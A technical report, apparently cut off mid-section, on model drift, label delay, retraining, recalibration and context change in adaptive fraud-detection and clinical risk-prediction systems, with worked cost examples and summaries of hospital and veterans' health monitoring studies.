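# Model drift, adversarial influence and context change in deployed adaptive analytics systems

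## What an adaptive analytics system is

An adaptive analytics system is software that produces scores, forecasts or alerts and updates its model from data it receives in use. The model is the part that turns inputs into a number, such as the probability that a card payment is fraudulent or that a customer will accept an offer. Banks and payment companies use these systems to catch fraud, and marketing departments use them to choose what to show to whom. Developers build in the updating because customers, markets and criminals change their behavior, and a model fitted to last year's behavior becomes less accurate. Updating also means that the model in use differs somewhat from any version that was tested, and that problems in the incoming data can carry over into the model.

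### The adaptation loop

The system works in a loop. Data arrive, such as the details of a payment, and the model scores them. A decision follows from the score, such as approving the payment, declining it or phoning the cardholder. The outcome may become known later, when the cardholder disputes the charge or enough time passes without a complaint. The system uses the inputs and outcomes collected so far to update the model, and the updated model scores the next payment.

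An adaptive analytics system may not observe the outcome of every decision. A bank that declines a payment, for example, often never finds out whether it was fraudulent, so the bank's past decisions partly determine which outcomes the system can learn from (a feedback loop).

"Adaptive analytics" has no standard definition, and vendors use the term for different products. FICO's *Fraud Detection*, a post by the credit-scoring company, uses it for fraud models whose weights shift as analysts confirm or clear suspicious payments. Pega's *Improving predictions dynamically with adaptive models*, the documentation for a customer-decision product, applies it to models that update after each customer's response to an offer. CelerData's *What Is Adaptive Analytics* defines it as the analysis of real-time data, which would include a sales dashboard that refreshes every second. This report uses the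 term only for systems whose model itself changes, because most of the problems specific to these systems start with that change. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, describes the common terminology of the surrounding field as nascent.

### A card-fraud screen

Suppose a payment company screens 100,000 card payments a day. For each payment, its model receives the amount, the merchant, the time and a summary of the card's recent history, and returns a score between 0 and 1. The system declines payments that score above a cutoff and approves the rest. Every week engineers retrain the model on a sliding window of past payments, which covers a fixed length of time and moves forward with the calendar. The company learns which approved payments were fraudulent only weeks later, when customers dispute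 them.

The company is invented, but its proportions are realistic. *How we built it*, a Stripe engineer's account of the payment company's fraud screen, reports that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and that the screen decides in under 100 milliseconds. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, found fraud in about 0.2 percent of more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders. The example uses the 0.2 percent rate, which gives 200 frauds a day.

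The delay in labelling payments is also realistic. Cardholders don't always read their statements promptly, and disputes involve paperwork. After a set number of days without a dispute, the company treats a payment as genuine by default, so unnoticed fraud enters the training data with the wrong label. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues mention one month as a typical delay, but disputes can come much later. According to *dispute timeframes*, a documentation page from the payment processor Adyen, cardholders generally have up to 120 days to dispute a payment, and up to 540 in some Visa and Mastercard cases. The example simplifies this by assuming a flat label delay of 30 days, whereas real disputes arrive at different times.

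### Inputs, outcomes and expected loss

X is the information the model receives about a payment, and Y is the outcome, with 1 for fraud and 0 for a genuine payment. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each combination of the two, such as a small purchase at a familiar supermarket that proves genuine or a large purchase from an unfamiliar country that proves fraudulent. The model's score estimates P(Y=1|X), the probability of fraud given the inputs, which follows from the joint distribution. The score and the cutoff together determine the decision f(X).

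A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) puts a number on how bad the decision f(x) was when the outcome turned out to be y. The simplest version charges 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. Expected loss is the average loss over everything the system might meet, with each case weighted by its probability:

L(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] = Σ P(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y), summed over all x and y.

Under 0-or-1 loss, expected loss is the error rate. Nobody knows P(X,Y) exactly, so engineers estimate L(f) by averaging the loss over payments whose outcomes they already know. A good test result can become outdated because L(f) depends on both f and P. If P changes, the expected loss can rise even if f stays the same.

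The choice of loss can change which model ranks higher. Suppose a missed fraud costs the company €100 and a wrongly declined genuine payment costs it €5. A model that approves everything misses all 200 frauds a day, an error rate of 0.2 percent, and costs €20,000. A second model catches 150 of the 200 frauds but declines 300 genuine payments. It makes 350 errors, or 0.35 percent, and costs €6,500. The first model has the lower error rate even though it catches no fraud and costs about three times as much.

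Dal Pozzolo and colleagues argue that weighting errors by cost leads a model to raise many false alarms, while investigators can check only a few alerts each day. They prefer to measure alert precision, the share of the top-ranked alerts that prove to be fraud. That seems right for a system that feeds a small team of investigators, but less so for one that declines payments automatically, where a false alarm blocks a customer's legitimate payment.

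### Forms of adaptation

An adaptive analytics system contrasts with a fixed model, which engineers fit once and leave in place. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) calls this a "static model", which keeps applying the fraud probabilities of its training period to later payments. A fixed model becomes outdated, but it gives the same payment the same score in March as in January, auditors can examine the exact model in use, and incoming data cannot corrupt it.

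Scheduled retraining replaces the model at set intervals. Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0*, a company announcement, describes Stripe training and evaluating new fraud models every day; the example system does so weekly. Some operators instead retrain when a statistical test indicates that the data have changed. Either way, the old model keeps making decisions while the new one is trained and deployed. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) simulated a case in which retraining was due every 500 steps but took 520. Because no new run could start while one was in progress, every second retraining was skipped, leaving about ten of the twenty budgeted.

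Each retraining uses data from a sliding window, which the label delay shifts into the past. With a delay of δ days and a window of M days, the model trained on day t learns from the payments of days t−δ−M+1 to t−δ. If the example system has a 90-day window and fraudsters switch methods on day 0, payments made after the switch start entering the training data on day 30 and fill half the window only around day 75. Retraining nightly instead of weekly would hardly help. A shorter window would turn over faster, but it would contain fewer frauds to learn from, about 1,600 in eight days compared with 18,000 in ninety.

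Dal Pozzolo and colleagues measured how a week's delay in receiving labels, which is short for card disputes, affects a classifier's performance. They compared a classifier trained on a recent week of payments, with the unrealistic assumption that every label was available immediately, against one trained on eight days of payments that lagged a week behind. The up-to-date classifier did better on its top alerts and ranked payments better overall.

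Online updating does away with the window. After each labelled example the system nudges the model's parameters θ a small step in the direction that would have reduced the loss on that example:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η · ∇ℓ,

where ∇ℓ is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, and η sets the size of the step. Old data fade as new steps overwrite them. A model can even start from nothing this way: Pega's begin by giving every customer a 50 percent chance of accepting an offer, and shift with each response.

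Dasari's study directly compares these forms with a fixed model. A simple linear classifier was run on one artificial data stream and two built from real records, one of network intrusions and one of loan defaults. Partway through each stream, the relation between inputs and outcomes changed. Average accuracy after the change was as follows.

| Data stream | Never updated | Retrained on a schedule | Updated after every example |
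|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 50.5% | 65.8% | 77.4% |
| Network intrusion | 28.7% | 84.4% | 96.0% |
| Loan default | 48.9% | 70.4% | 71.5% |

The fixed model did no better than a coin toss on two of the streams and much worse on the third, so the case for adapting looks strong. The evidence for updating after every example is weaker than the table suggests. Dasari assumed that the true label arrives immediately after each prediction, and says that label delay remains untested. In the fraud example, an online update would learn from payments made a month earlier. Most of the drift was also injected artificially, which guaranteed that there was something to adapt to.

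Other methods need no labels. Test-time adaptation, as *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026) defines it, modifies an already trained model using the unlabelled inputs it receives in use, guided mainly by the model's own predictions. One common technique, which *Predict the Retrieval! Test time adaptation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) lists among the field's advances, is entropy minimisation, which adjusts the model to make its predictions on the new inputs more decisive, moving a 60–40 prediction towards 90–10. Some versions reset the model after each adaptation, while others keep the changes and build on them. A fraud screen using test-time adaptation could respond the same day, but the procedure doesn't check whether the more decisive prediction is correct.

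Users can also supply corrections. When an analyst at a bank confirms or clears a suspicious payment, FICO's software uses the verdict to adjust the weights of the model's predictive features. The company expects this to help mostly with payments close to the cutoff, though it gives no figures. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* describes a similar process, in which businesses mark payments as fraudulent.

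Such feedback is quick but biased, because analysts mostly look at what the model has already flagged. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore trained one classifier on investigators' verdicts and another on the slow, complete labels, and averaged the two scores. They tested this on ten short streams, each made by joining payments from non-consecutive months to create an abrupt change in the middle. The quick feedback helped despite its bias: after the change, the share of checked cards that proved fraudulent fell by 7.7 percent with the combined model and by 12.5 percent with slow labels alone. The running example leaves investigators out and relies on disputes.

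### What a failure costs

When an adaptive system goes wrong, the damage depends on how much worse its decisions get, how many it makes, and how long this lasts:

extra wrong decisions = added error rate × decisions per day × days until someone detects and stops the failure.

Suppose the fraud screen's error rate rises by 0.5 percentage points, from 0.35 to 0.85 percent, and the company takes 60 days to notice and fix the problem. At 100,000 decisions a day, that makes 0.005 × 100,000 × 60 = 30,000 extra wrong decisions. This calculation assumes that the error rate jumps at once and stays there. If the increase instead grew steadily from zero to 0.5 points over the 60 days, the total would be about half as large.

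It is safer to run the formula separately for each kind of error, because the overall error rate combines missed frauds with declined legitimate payments. In the example, half a percentage point is 500 errors a day. There are only 200 frauds a day to miss, so unless fraud has increased, at least 300 of those errors must be legitimate payments that the system declined. A rise in missed fraud is easier to overlook. If the screen went from catching 150 frauds a day to catching 50, the error rate would rise by only 0.1 points, but the company would let through 6,000 more frauds over 60 days.

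The delay can be longer than sixty days. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the wait for labels a "blind period". Regulated institutions also add their own validation procedures, and according to the paper, the time between detecting a possible problem and confirming it from real outcomes can reach six months or longer. Over 180 days, the same half-point fault would produce 90,000 wrong decisions.

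A rise in the error rate can have three different causes. Model drift is the loss of a model's validity because the joint distribution P(X,Y) has moved away from the one it was fitted to, as when customers start shopping in a new way. Context change is a change in the conditions of use that the system's validity depended on, whether or not the data distribution moves, as when the company starts using the fraud score to close accounts. Adversarial influence is the deliberate manipulation of a system's inputs, training data or feedback to change its decisions, as when a fraud ring disguises its payments or plants false training examples (poisoning).

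## Model drift

The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, P(X,Y), can change in several ways. Some of these changes don't harm the model's performance, and retraining isn't always the right response to those that do.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

The joint distribution splits into two factors, and there are two ways to split it:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y).

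P(x) is how common payments like x are, and P(y|x) is how often such payments are fraudulent or genuine. P(y) is how common fraud is overall, and P(x|y) describes what fraudulent and genuine payments look like. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) use these factors to define the standard kinds of drift in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, a review of how medical models degrade.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. For example, the payment company signs up an airline, and large foreign purchases become more common, but each kind of purchase is as likely to be fraudulent as before. In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. A leak of card numbers raises the fraud rate from 0.2 to 0.4 percent, but the additional frauds look like the old ones. In concept drift, P(y|x) changes. Fraudsters who used to buy electronics start buying small gift cards, so small gift card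 purchases, which were almost always genuine, are now more likely to be fraudulent.

Label shift affects P(y|x) too. Bayes' rule gives the odds of fraud for a payment x as

P(1|x) / P(0|x) = [P(x|1) / P(x|0)] · [P(1) / P(0)].

When the fraud rate doubles but fraud looks the same, only the ratio of fraudulent to legitimate payments changes, from 0.2/99.8 to 0.4/99.6. This roughly doubles the odds of fraud for every payment. A payment that should have scored 0.50 should now score 0.67, and one that should have scored 0.02 should now score about 0.04, but their ranking by suspicion stays the same. It is useful to reserve the term "concept drift" for changes that a different fraud rate can't explain, because those can change the ranking.

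Real changes often combine these kinds of drift. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* examines the performance of EuroSCORE, a formula that predicts deaths after heart surgery, on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Observed mortality fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6 to 7.6 percent. If the formula stayed the same, predictions rose because patients had more recorded risk factors, which is covariate shift. A smaller share of patients died despite this, so the same risk factors were also associated with lower mortality than before.

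### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

Drift also varies in timing. Dasari simulated sudden drift, as when a fraud ring changes its method overnight; gradual drift, as when customers' habits change over weeks; and recurring drift, in which two states alternate. For sudden and gradual drift on the artificial data stream, scheduled retraining raised accuracy after the change by about 21 percentage points compared with a model that was never updated, but for recurring drift the gain was only 3.5 points.

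Recurring drift, such as Christmas shopping, is hard to handle with a sliding window. With a 90-day window and a 30-day label delay, the model that the company trains on December 1 uses payments made between August 4 and November 1, which include no Christmas shopping. The model trained on March 1 uses payments from November 2 to January 30, which include the Christmas period, but it will score payments made in spring.

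### Harmless and harmful drift

Whether drift does damage depends on the expected loss, and a short calculation separates the two ways in which that loss can change. Let r(x) be the average loss on payments like x, so that L = Σ P(x) · r(x). If the model stays the same and the distribution moves,

L(new) − L(old) = Σ [P(new)(x) − P(old)(x)] · r(old)(x) + Σ P(new)(x) · [r(new)(x) − r(old)(x)].

The sum with the old losses measures the effect of a different mix of payments. Under pure covariate shift, it equals the whole change in loss, and it is negative when payments move towards kinds the model handles well. The other sum measures the effect of changed outcomes for the same kind of payment. A shift is harmful when the two sums add up to more than a tolerance the company set in advance.

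Suppose a fraud screen checks 100,000 payments a day, half made in shops and half online. It gets 0.1 percent of the shop payments and 0.6 percent of the online payments wrong, which makes 350 errors a day. A supermarket chain then joins and an online retailer leaves, so the mix becomes 90 percent shop payments and 10 percent online. Alternatively, the mix stays the same, but fraudsters switch 100 of the frauds that the screen used to catch each day to small gift-card purchases, which it approves.

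| | Errors in shops | Errors online | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 of 50,000 | 300 of 50,000 | 0.35% |
| Large covariate shift | 90 of 90,000 | 60 of 10,000 | 0.15% |
| Small concept drift | 50 of 50,000 | 400 of 50,000 | 0.45% |

The covariate shift moves 40 percent of all payments from one category to the other and more than halves the error rate. The concept drift involves only one payment in a thousand, but it raises the daily cost of errors from €6,500 to €16,500, assuming that a missed fraud costs €100 and a declined genuine payment costs €5. A monitor that compares only the inputs would probably detect the covariate shift but miss the concept drift.

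Real card data can also drift without harm. Dasari examined a public dataset of 590,000 transactions and found that 190 of its 428 input features had shifted significantly between the earlier and later halves, but the model's performance did not consistently get worse. Part of the explanation may be that with so many transactions, a statistical test detects even very small differences.

*Failing Loudly* (2018), an early comparison of methods for detecting shift, observed that distributions shift constantly and that the changes are often benign. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argued that alarms should depend more on whether a shift is harmful than on whether it is covariate or label shift. That is right for alarms, but the kind of drift still matters when engineers choose a repair. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues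 (2026) used 14 datasets to test a monitor for models pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. They evaluated it separately on harmful and benign shifts, because methods that look only for changes in the inputs also react to changes that do not reduce accuracy.

### Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals usually learn what happened to a patient whether or not a model raised an alert, which makes drift easier to measure in hospitals than at a company that never learns the outcome of a declined payment. The two studies below predate 2025 and use patient records from 2021 or earlier, so they are evidence about the models and hospitals of that time.

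*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) trained neural networks on intensive-care records from one Boston hospital, using patients from 2008–2010, to predict four outcomes four hours after admission. It then tested them on later patients, up to 2017–2019. Performance fell most for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with a drop in AUROC of 0.09. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who develops the condition above one who doesn't, where 0.5 is random ranking and 1 is perfect ranking.

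Guo and colleagues calculated how many errors this would mean per 100 patients, of whom 11 develop sepsis, if doctors acted on any predicted risk above 10 percent.

| Years of training data | Years of test data | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

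After close to a decade without an update, the model thus missed about one more case and raised about seven more false alarms. This decline was the worst of the four tasks, and it was harmful but not a collapse. Adding data up to 2016 reduced both kinds of error. The model in the last row is a best case that no hospital could have had in time, since it learned from the same years it was tested on. Grouping the data into three-year blocks also hides whether performance declined steadily or suddenly.

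Guo and colleagues also used the Boston data to test whether a model can learn in advance to withstand drift. They tried several methods for finding patterns common to all periods, and none clearly beat ordinary training on the same years. Nguyen and colleagues got a similar result with a recent model whose developers had trained it on simulated drift. Every harmful shift remained harmful, and the model did measurably worse than the standard version on three of the 14 datasets.

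A model can also keep its ranking ability and still become harder to use. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, studied about 371,000 cases at two German hospitals, a community hospital and a heart and diabetes center. They trained separate models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury on earlier years, then tested them on 2018–2021 at the community hospital and 2019–2021 at the heart center. AUROC did not change significantly for any of the six models. At the community hospital, however, sepsis alerts rose from 119 to 172 per 1,000 patients between the first and last years, although about 17 per 1,000 had sepsis in both. The increase probably occurred because patients' records had grown longer and gave the model more observations. At the heart center, the alert rate stayed flat.

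Cabanillas Silva and colleagues conclude that the models lost no clinical utility, because their net benefit did not change significantly. Net benefit is the share of patients correctly flagged minus a weighted share of false alarms:

net benefit = true positives/N − (false positives/N) · t/(1−t),

where N is the number of patients and t is the alert threshold. For sepsis the threshold was about 2.7 percent, so a false alarm counts only about 1/36 as much as a detected case. If nearly all of the 53 additional alerts were false, they would together weigh about as much as one and a half missed cases. Nurses who have to respond to 45 percent more alerts may reasonably weigh them differently.

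The largest recent field measurement comes from the US Veterans Health Administration, which uses an algorithm to estimate veterans' risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. Several offices treat the top tenth of scores as high-risk. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 27.8 million yearly observations of veterans from 2016 to 2021. The researchers recalculated all the scores with the original formula, including for years before the algorithm's deployment in 2019, and found no significant drift before the pandemic. Over the whole period, accuracy and AUROC stayed stable, but the share of flagged patients who were hospitalized or died within 90 days fell from 18.3 to 14.3 percent, which meant about 18,000 more false positives.

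Most of that fall occurred because hospitalization or death became rarer, dropping from 3.8 to 3.0 percent of veterans, while the rule still flagged one in ten. At the start, the flagged group contained 48 percent of all cases. If that proportion had stayed the same, the share of correct flags would still have fallen to 14.4 percent. So the algorithm ranked veterans about as well as before. A retrained model that ranked them equally well would have produced the same decline, and flagging fewer people would have helped more.

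Smaller live tests are harder to interpret. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (2026) reports a significant but modest fall in AUROC when a model that predicts deaths after surgery was put into use. However, the training data also included outpatients, so the fall may reflect a different group of patients as much as the passage of time.

### The claim that 91 percent of models degrade

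A much higher estimate of drift, 91 percent, circulates in the industry. NannyML's *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time* (2023) and Fiddler AI's *91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time*, both from companies that sell model monitoring, use the figure in their titles as though it applied to machine-learning models in general.

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested four standard types of model on each of 32 datasets and observed degradation in 91 percent of the 128 combinations. Fifteen of the datasets covered flight delays at US airports, eleven covered stock prices, four covered waiting times at hospital clinics and two covered the weather in Basel. For each combination, they repeatedly picked a random date, trained the model on the year before it, and measured how the error grew as the model got older.

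None of these models was deployed or updated, so the figure can't be a failure rate for deployed systems, let alone adaptive ones. The 128 combinations are also far from independent. Four models share each dataset, and 26 of the 32 datasets cover airports or stocks. Airports tend to have good and bad days together, and so do stocks. All the models predicted quantities, such as minutes or prices, whereas a fraud screen predicts a category. Vela and colleagues also don't say how much the error had to grow to count as degradation.

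The choice of data could bias the figure in either direction. Vela and colleagues excluded datasets with abrupt changes, which probably made degradation less severe than it would be in practice. Including stock prices would have the opposite effect, because a random forest, one of the four model types, can't predict a price above the highest one in its training data, so its error grows whenever the market rises for long enough.

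The study's comparison of models is more useful. On the same weather data, a linear model stayed accurate for years, while a neural network deteriorated sharply after about a year. These results support the conclusion that models differ greatly in how sensitive they are to the same drift. Vela and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the aging of models is a separate phenomenon from drift in the data. If a frozen model's expected loss rises, the distribution must have changed, even if nobody can see the change on a chart.

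### The case for and against routine retraining

The usual argument for routine retraining is that the world changes, so a model should learn from recent data. Good evidence supports this. More recent data improved the Boston sepsis model, and scheduled retraining did much better than a fixed model in Dasari's tests. In the simulation of sudden drift, scheduled retraining also beat two methods that retrained only after a sign of trouble, with 70 percent accuracy compared with about 61 percent, partly because false alarms used up the limited number of retrainings before the drift began. But the argument assumes that recent labels exist, represent the cases the model will score and have not been deliberately falsified, and that the change will last.

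Refitting a model on recent labels can make it less accurate if there are too few of them. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, published in August 2026, tested refitting a risk score on only 250 newly labelled teenagers. This lowered AUROC by about 0.04 compared with leaving the score unchanged. A typical sample of 250 contained only 19 to 27 suicide attempts, too few to re-estimate the whole score reliably. The problem is worse for rarer outcomes. A random sample of 250 card payments would contain, on average, 0.5 frauds. The fraud screen has far more data overall, but if a new fraud method accounts for ten frauds a day, the first weekly retraining that includes a full week of it has only 70 examples.

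Updating a model can make it less accurate even when nothing has changed, because each new fit also captures random variation in its sample. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* simulated a hospital with a constant rate of events. The updated models' risk predictions were slightly less accurate than those of the model that was not updated.

Recent labels may also be unrepresentative. The fraud screen's newest labels come mostly from payments that the previous model rated as safe. Medicine has a similar problem, because doctors treat the patients a model flags, which changes their outcomes. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation in which models retrained after such changes did worse than the original in every scenario. Older labels can be unrepresentative too. At the German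 heart center, recorded delirium became more common as staff made an effort to recognize it, and Cabanillas Silva and colleagues excluded the earlier years because many cases had probably gone unrecorded.

The assumption that nobody has manipulated the training data is harder to justify in fraud detection than in medicine, because fraudsters have a reason to make their payments look genuine in that data. A system that gives recent data more weight will also be more influenced by any misleading payments they planted recently.

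Even accurate labels help only if the change lasts longer than the model takes to learn from it. If a fraud ring uses a new method for two weeks, the example system receives the first labels for those payments about two weeks after the ring has stopped. The payments then stay in the training window until day 132, so the model keeps learning from an attack that has ended. Guan and colleagues warn that updates can also make a model forget what it learned from older cases, which it would need for similar cases in the future. In the fraud example, an old method may work again once it has been out of the 90-day window for a while.

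A longer window reduces this forgetting and can cover seasonal patterns. When Vela and colleagues gave a neural network three months of weather data instead of a year, its errors varied more with the seasons and peaked higher. But in a year-long window, many months of older data would dilute the examples of a new fraud method. Which problem is worse depends on how often the relevant changes happen, so a company has to test window lengths on its own historical data.

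*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the decision as a trade-off between costs. One method it describes estimates a "staleness cost", the loss from keeping the old model, and retrains when that cost passes a threshold. For the fraud screen, retraining pays if

(daily loss with the old model − daily loss with the new one) × days the improvement lasts > cost of retraining.

A retrained model has to be validated and may turn out worse than the one it replaces. Weekly retraining by default makes sense if validation takes little work, the risk of a worse model is low, and the company tests each candidate before using it. If validation takes a month, as it can in a regulated bank, retraining after every small shift is hard to justify.

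### When recalibration is enough

Recalibration corrects the scores and leaves the rest of the model alone. A common version adjusts the log-odds of the old score p:

log[q/(1−q)] = a + b · log[p/(1−p)],

where q is the corrected score. The intercept a raises or lowers all scores, and the slope b spreads them out or pulls them together. Engineers estimate these two numbers from recent outcomes, instead of refitting what may be hundreds of parameters. As long as b is positive, the payments keep their order.

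This is exactly the correction that label shift needs. When the fraud rate doubles, every payment's odds of being fraudulent also about double, so b stays at 1 and a is about 0.7, the logarithm of 2. At the costs in the example, the company should decline a payment when the probability of fraud exceeds 5/105, or 4.8 percent. After the fraud rate doubles, a payment that the old model scores at 2.4 percent has about a 4.8 percent chance of being fraudulent. Without recalibration, the company would approve payments scored between 2.4 and 4.8 percent and lose money on them.

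Older medical studies suggest that this kind of correction often achieves most of what a full refit would. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* (2017) used the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, where lower is better. The original model scored 0.172 on later patients. The score fell to 0.165 with a corrected intercept, 0.158 with the slope corrected as well, and 0.157 with a full refit. A formal test still favored refitting, and adding a new blood measurement improved the score to 0.150, which no recalibration could have done. In *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* (November 2026), correcting the intercept was simple and consistent, while a model fitted only to the new patients gave more variable results.

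Recalibration can't repair a ranking that has gone wrong. If fraudsters move to small gift-card purchases, which the model ranks near the bottom, raising every score would make the system decline many genuine payments before it reached the fraudulent ones. The model has to learn the new pattern through retraining or a new input. Recalibration also doesn't help a system that acts on ranks, such as the veterans' score, which flags the top tenth whatever the probabilities are. Kolla and colleagues recommend recalibration for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones. That is a reasonable starting point, but recalibration can handle some large shifts, such as a doubling of fraud, and can't handle some small ones, such as the gift-card fraud. It is safer to check first whether the model still ranks recent cases well.

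The two methods can also be combined. *Temporal recalibration for improving prognostic model development and risk predictions*, a 2020 study of survival predictions, estimated the effect of each risk factor from a decade of patient data and the overall level of risk from only the last two years. A fraud screen could do the same, learning what fraud looks like from the 18,000 frauds in its 90-day window and estimating the current fraud rate from the 1,400 in the latest labelled week. That rate would be accurate to within about 5 percent, although it would still be a month old.

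## Unanticipated context change

An adaptive system can fail while its model and data stay the same, because its validity also depends on the conditions in which people use it. A change in any of these conditions is a context change. For the fraud screen, the conditions that matter are who receives the score, which decision they base on it, what harm a wrong decision causes, how merchants and software record the inputs, and what happens after the system declines a payment.

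Hospitals have to settle similar points before they deploy a model. In *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers*, Poddar, Marwaha and colleagues (2024) recommend that a team first agree on which clinical decision the model will affect, who will see its output, in what situation, and what that person can do about it. One of their models estimates whether a patient with chronic bowel inflammation will need surgery within six months, and gastroenterologists use it during an office visit to decide whether to consult a surgeon. If an insurer used the same estimate to set premiums for the same patients, the user, the decision and the consequences of an error would all be different. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, also recommends asking who bears the consequences when a model is wrong.

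A context change is unanticipated when the designers' documented assumptions do not cover it, even if somebody could have predicted it. Epidemiologists had long expected a pandemic, but COVID-19 was an unanticipated change for a hospital model whose documented assumptions did not include one.

### Changed use

Context change is distinct from drift, which raises the expected loss by changing the data distribution. A new use can raise the expected loss even when the data distribution stays the same, because it can change the loss function.

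Suppose a hospital scores 1,000 ward patients, 50 of whom will deteriorate. The score flags 100 patients, including 35 of the 50. Its designers meant a flag to prompt a bedside check, so each of the 65 false alarms takes a nurse ten minutes, and nurses on their usual rounds still see the 15 patients the score missed. Then intensive-care beds run short, and the hospital starts giving them only to flagged patients. The score still flags 70 percent of the patients who deteriorate, and 35 percent of its flags are still correct. But the 15 missed patients now get no intensive-care bed, and a patient flagged in error may occupy a bed that one of them needs.

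| Use of the score | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed patient | Total cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside check | 1 | 10 | 65 × 1 + 15 × 10 = 215 |
| Rationing beds | 20 | 100 | 65 × 20 + 15 × 100 = 2,800 |

The unit costs are invented, but any realistic values would also show a large increase. A monitor that tracked the inputs, outcomes and accuracy of the score would detect no change.

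During the pandemic, US hospitals came close to using the SOFA score for a purpose it was not designed for. The score summarizes how badly a patient's organs are failing and was originally meant for monitoring intensive-care patients with sepsis. Crisis plans then adopted it for deciding who would get intensive care if there was not enough for everyone, with priority for the lowest scores. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) tested the score for this use on 7,660 patients at 22 Midwestern hospitals. At the ten hospitals used for validation, its AUROC was 0.54, barely better than random ranking, and adding the patient's age raised it to 0.62. The average score was 6.25 for patients under 40 and 5.30 for patients over 80, so the score would on average have favored the older group, even though 31 percent of them died, compared with 5 percent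 of the younger group.

None of these hospitals actually rationed life support, so the harm is a projection. Some of the poor ranking may also come from COVID itself, because Hermsen and colleagues built a sample that was 90 percent COVID-positive to imitate a severe surge. The planners had some reason to choose SOFA. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* notes that earlier research had validated the score as a predictor of hospital survival in diverse groups of patients. That research did not establish that SOFA could rank patients who all needed life support, which is harder.

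The fraud screen has the same weakness, because its 4.8 percent cutoff is right only for declining payments. Another department might start using the score to close accounts. If closing a genuine customer's account costs €300 and leaving a fraudulent one open costs €100, closing an account reduces expected losses only when the probability of fraud exceeds 300/(300 + 100), or 75 percent. A payment scored at 10 percent should be declined, but closing the account would cost €270 on average to avoid an average loss of €10.

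It is more practical to treat changed use as a separate problem than as drift, and to look for it outside the payment data, for example in the list of departments that receive the score. Changed use would count as concept drift if Y stood for the harm a decision causes instead of for fraud, because the new use would then change P(Y|X). This definition is consistent, but it helps only a company that records the harm for every payment. A monitor that compares scores with fraud labels would still not detect the change.

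Using a system for a new purpose can be justified. Respondents to a pilot survey, *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, disagreed about whether health professionals should use AI only for its intended purpose. Some feared that a strict rule would stifle innovation and wondered about an approval process for other uses, while others thought the risk of harm was too great. An approval process seems better because a hospital can often test a new use on past records first, as Hermsen and colleagues did.

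### Changed measurement

Suppose a laboratory replaces a blood test with one that reads 50 percent higher on the same sample. A patient whose result used to be 40 now gets 60, under the same name and in the same unit. A model that learned to treat results above 50 as dangerous will flag this patient, although the patient's health has not changed. Li and Plebani (2026), in *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*, warn that a model trained on one method or instrument may not perform as well on another, even when the test's name and unit are the same. They recommend recording the measurement procedure, the instrument platform, its calibration status and the reference interval along with each model's inputs.

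Unlike changed use, changed measurement shows up as drift, because it shifts both the distribution of recorded values and their relation to the outcome. Identifying it as a context change still matters because the right repair depends on the cause. Engineers who know about the new test can divide its results by 1.5 and keep using the old model the same day. (Real tests may not differ by a constant factor, in which case the laboratory has to run both on the same samples to work out a conversion.) Engineers who see only drift would probably retrain the model. If the label delay and training window were the same as the fraud screen's, the retrained model would learn from a mixture of old and new readings until day 120.

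### The Toronto study

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested how well a monitor detects such changes in hospital data. They used the records of 143,049 patients on the general medicine wards of five academic and two community hospitals in Toronto between January 2010 and August 2020. Each day, a neural network used 91 inputs, such as laboratory results, imaging reports and blood transfusions, to predict whether a patient would die in the hospital within two weeks. The monitor compared the network's predictions for one group of patients with its predictions for another, so it did not need data on which patients died.

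Subasri and colleagues checked differences between patients, between hospitals and over time.

| Change | Did the monitor detect a shift? |
|---|---|
| Patient's sex | No |
| Patients under 65 | Yes, and more for younger groups |
| Admission from a nursing home or another acute-care institution | Yes |
| Model from academic hospitals used at community hospitals | No |
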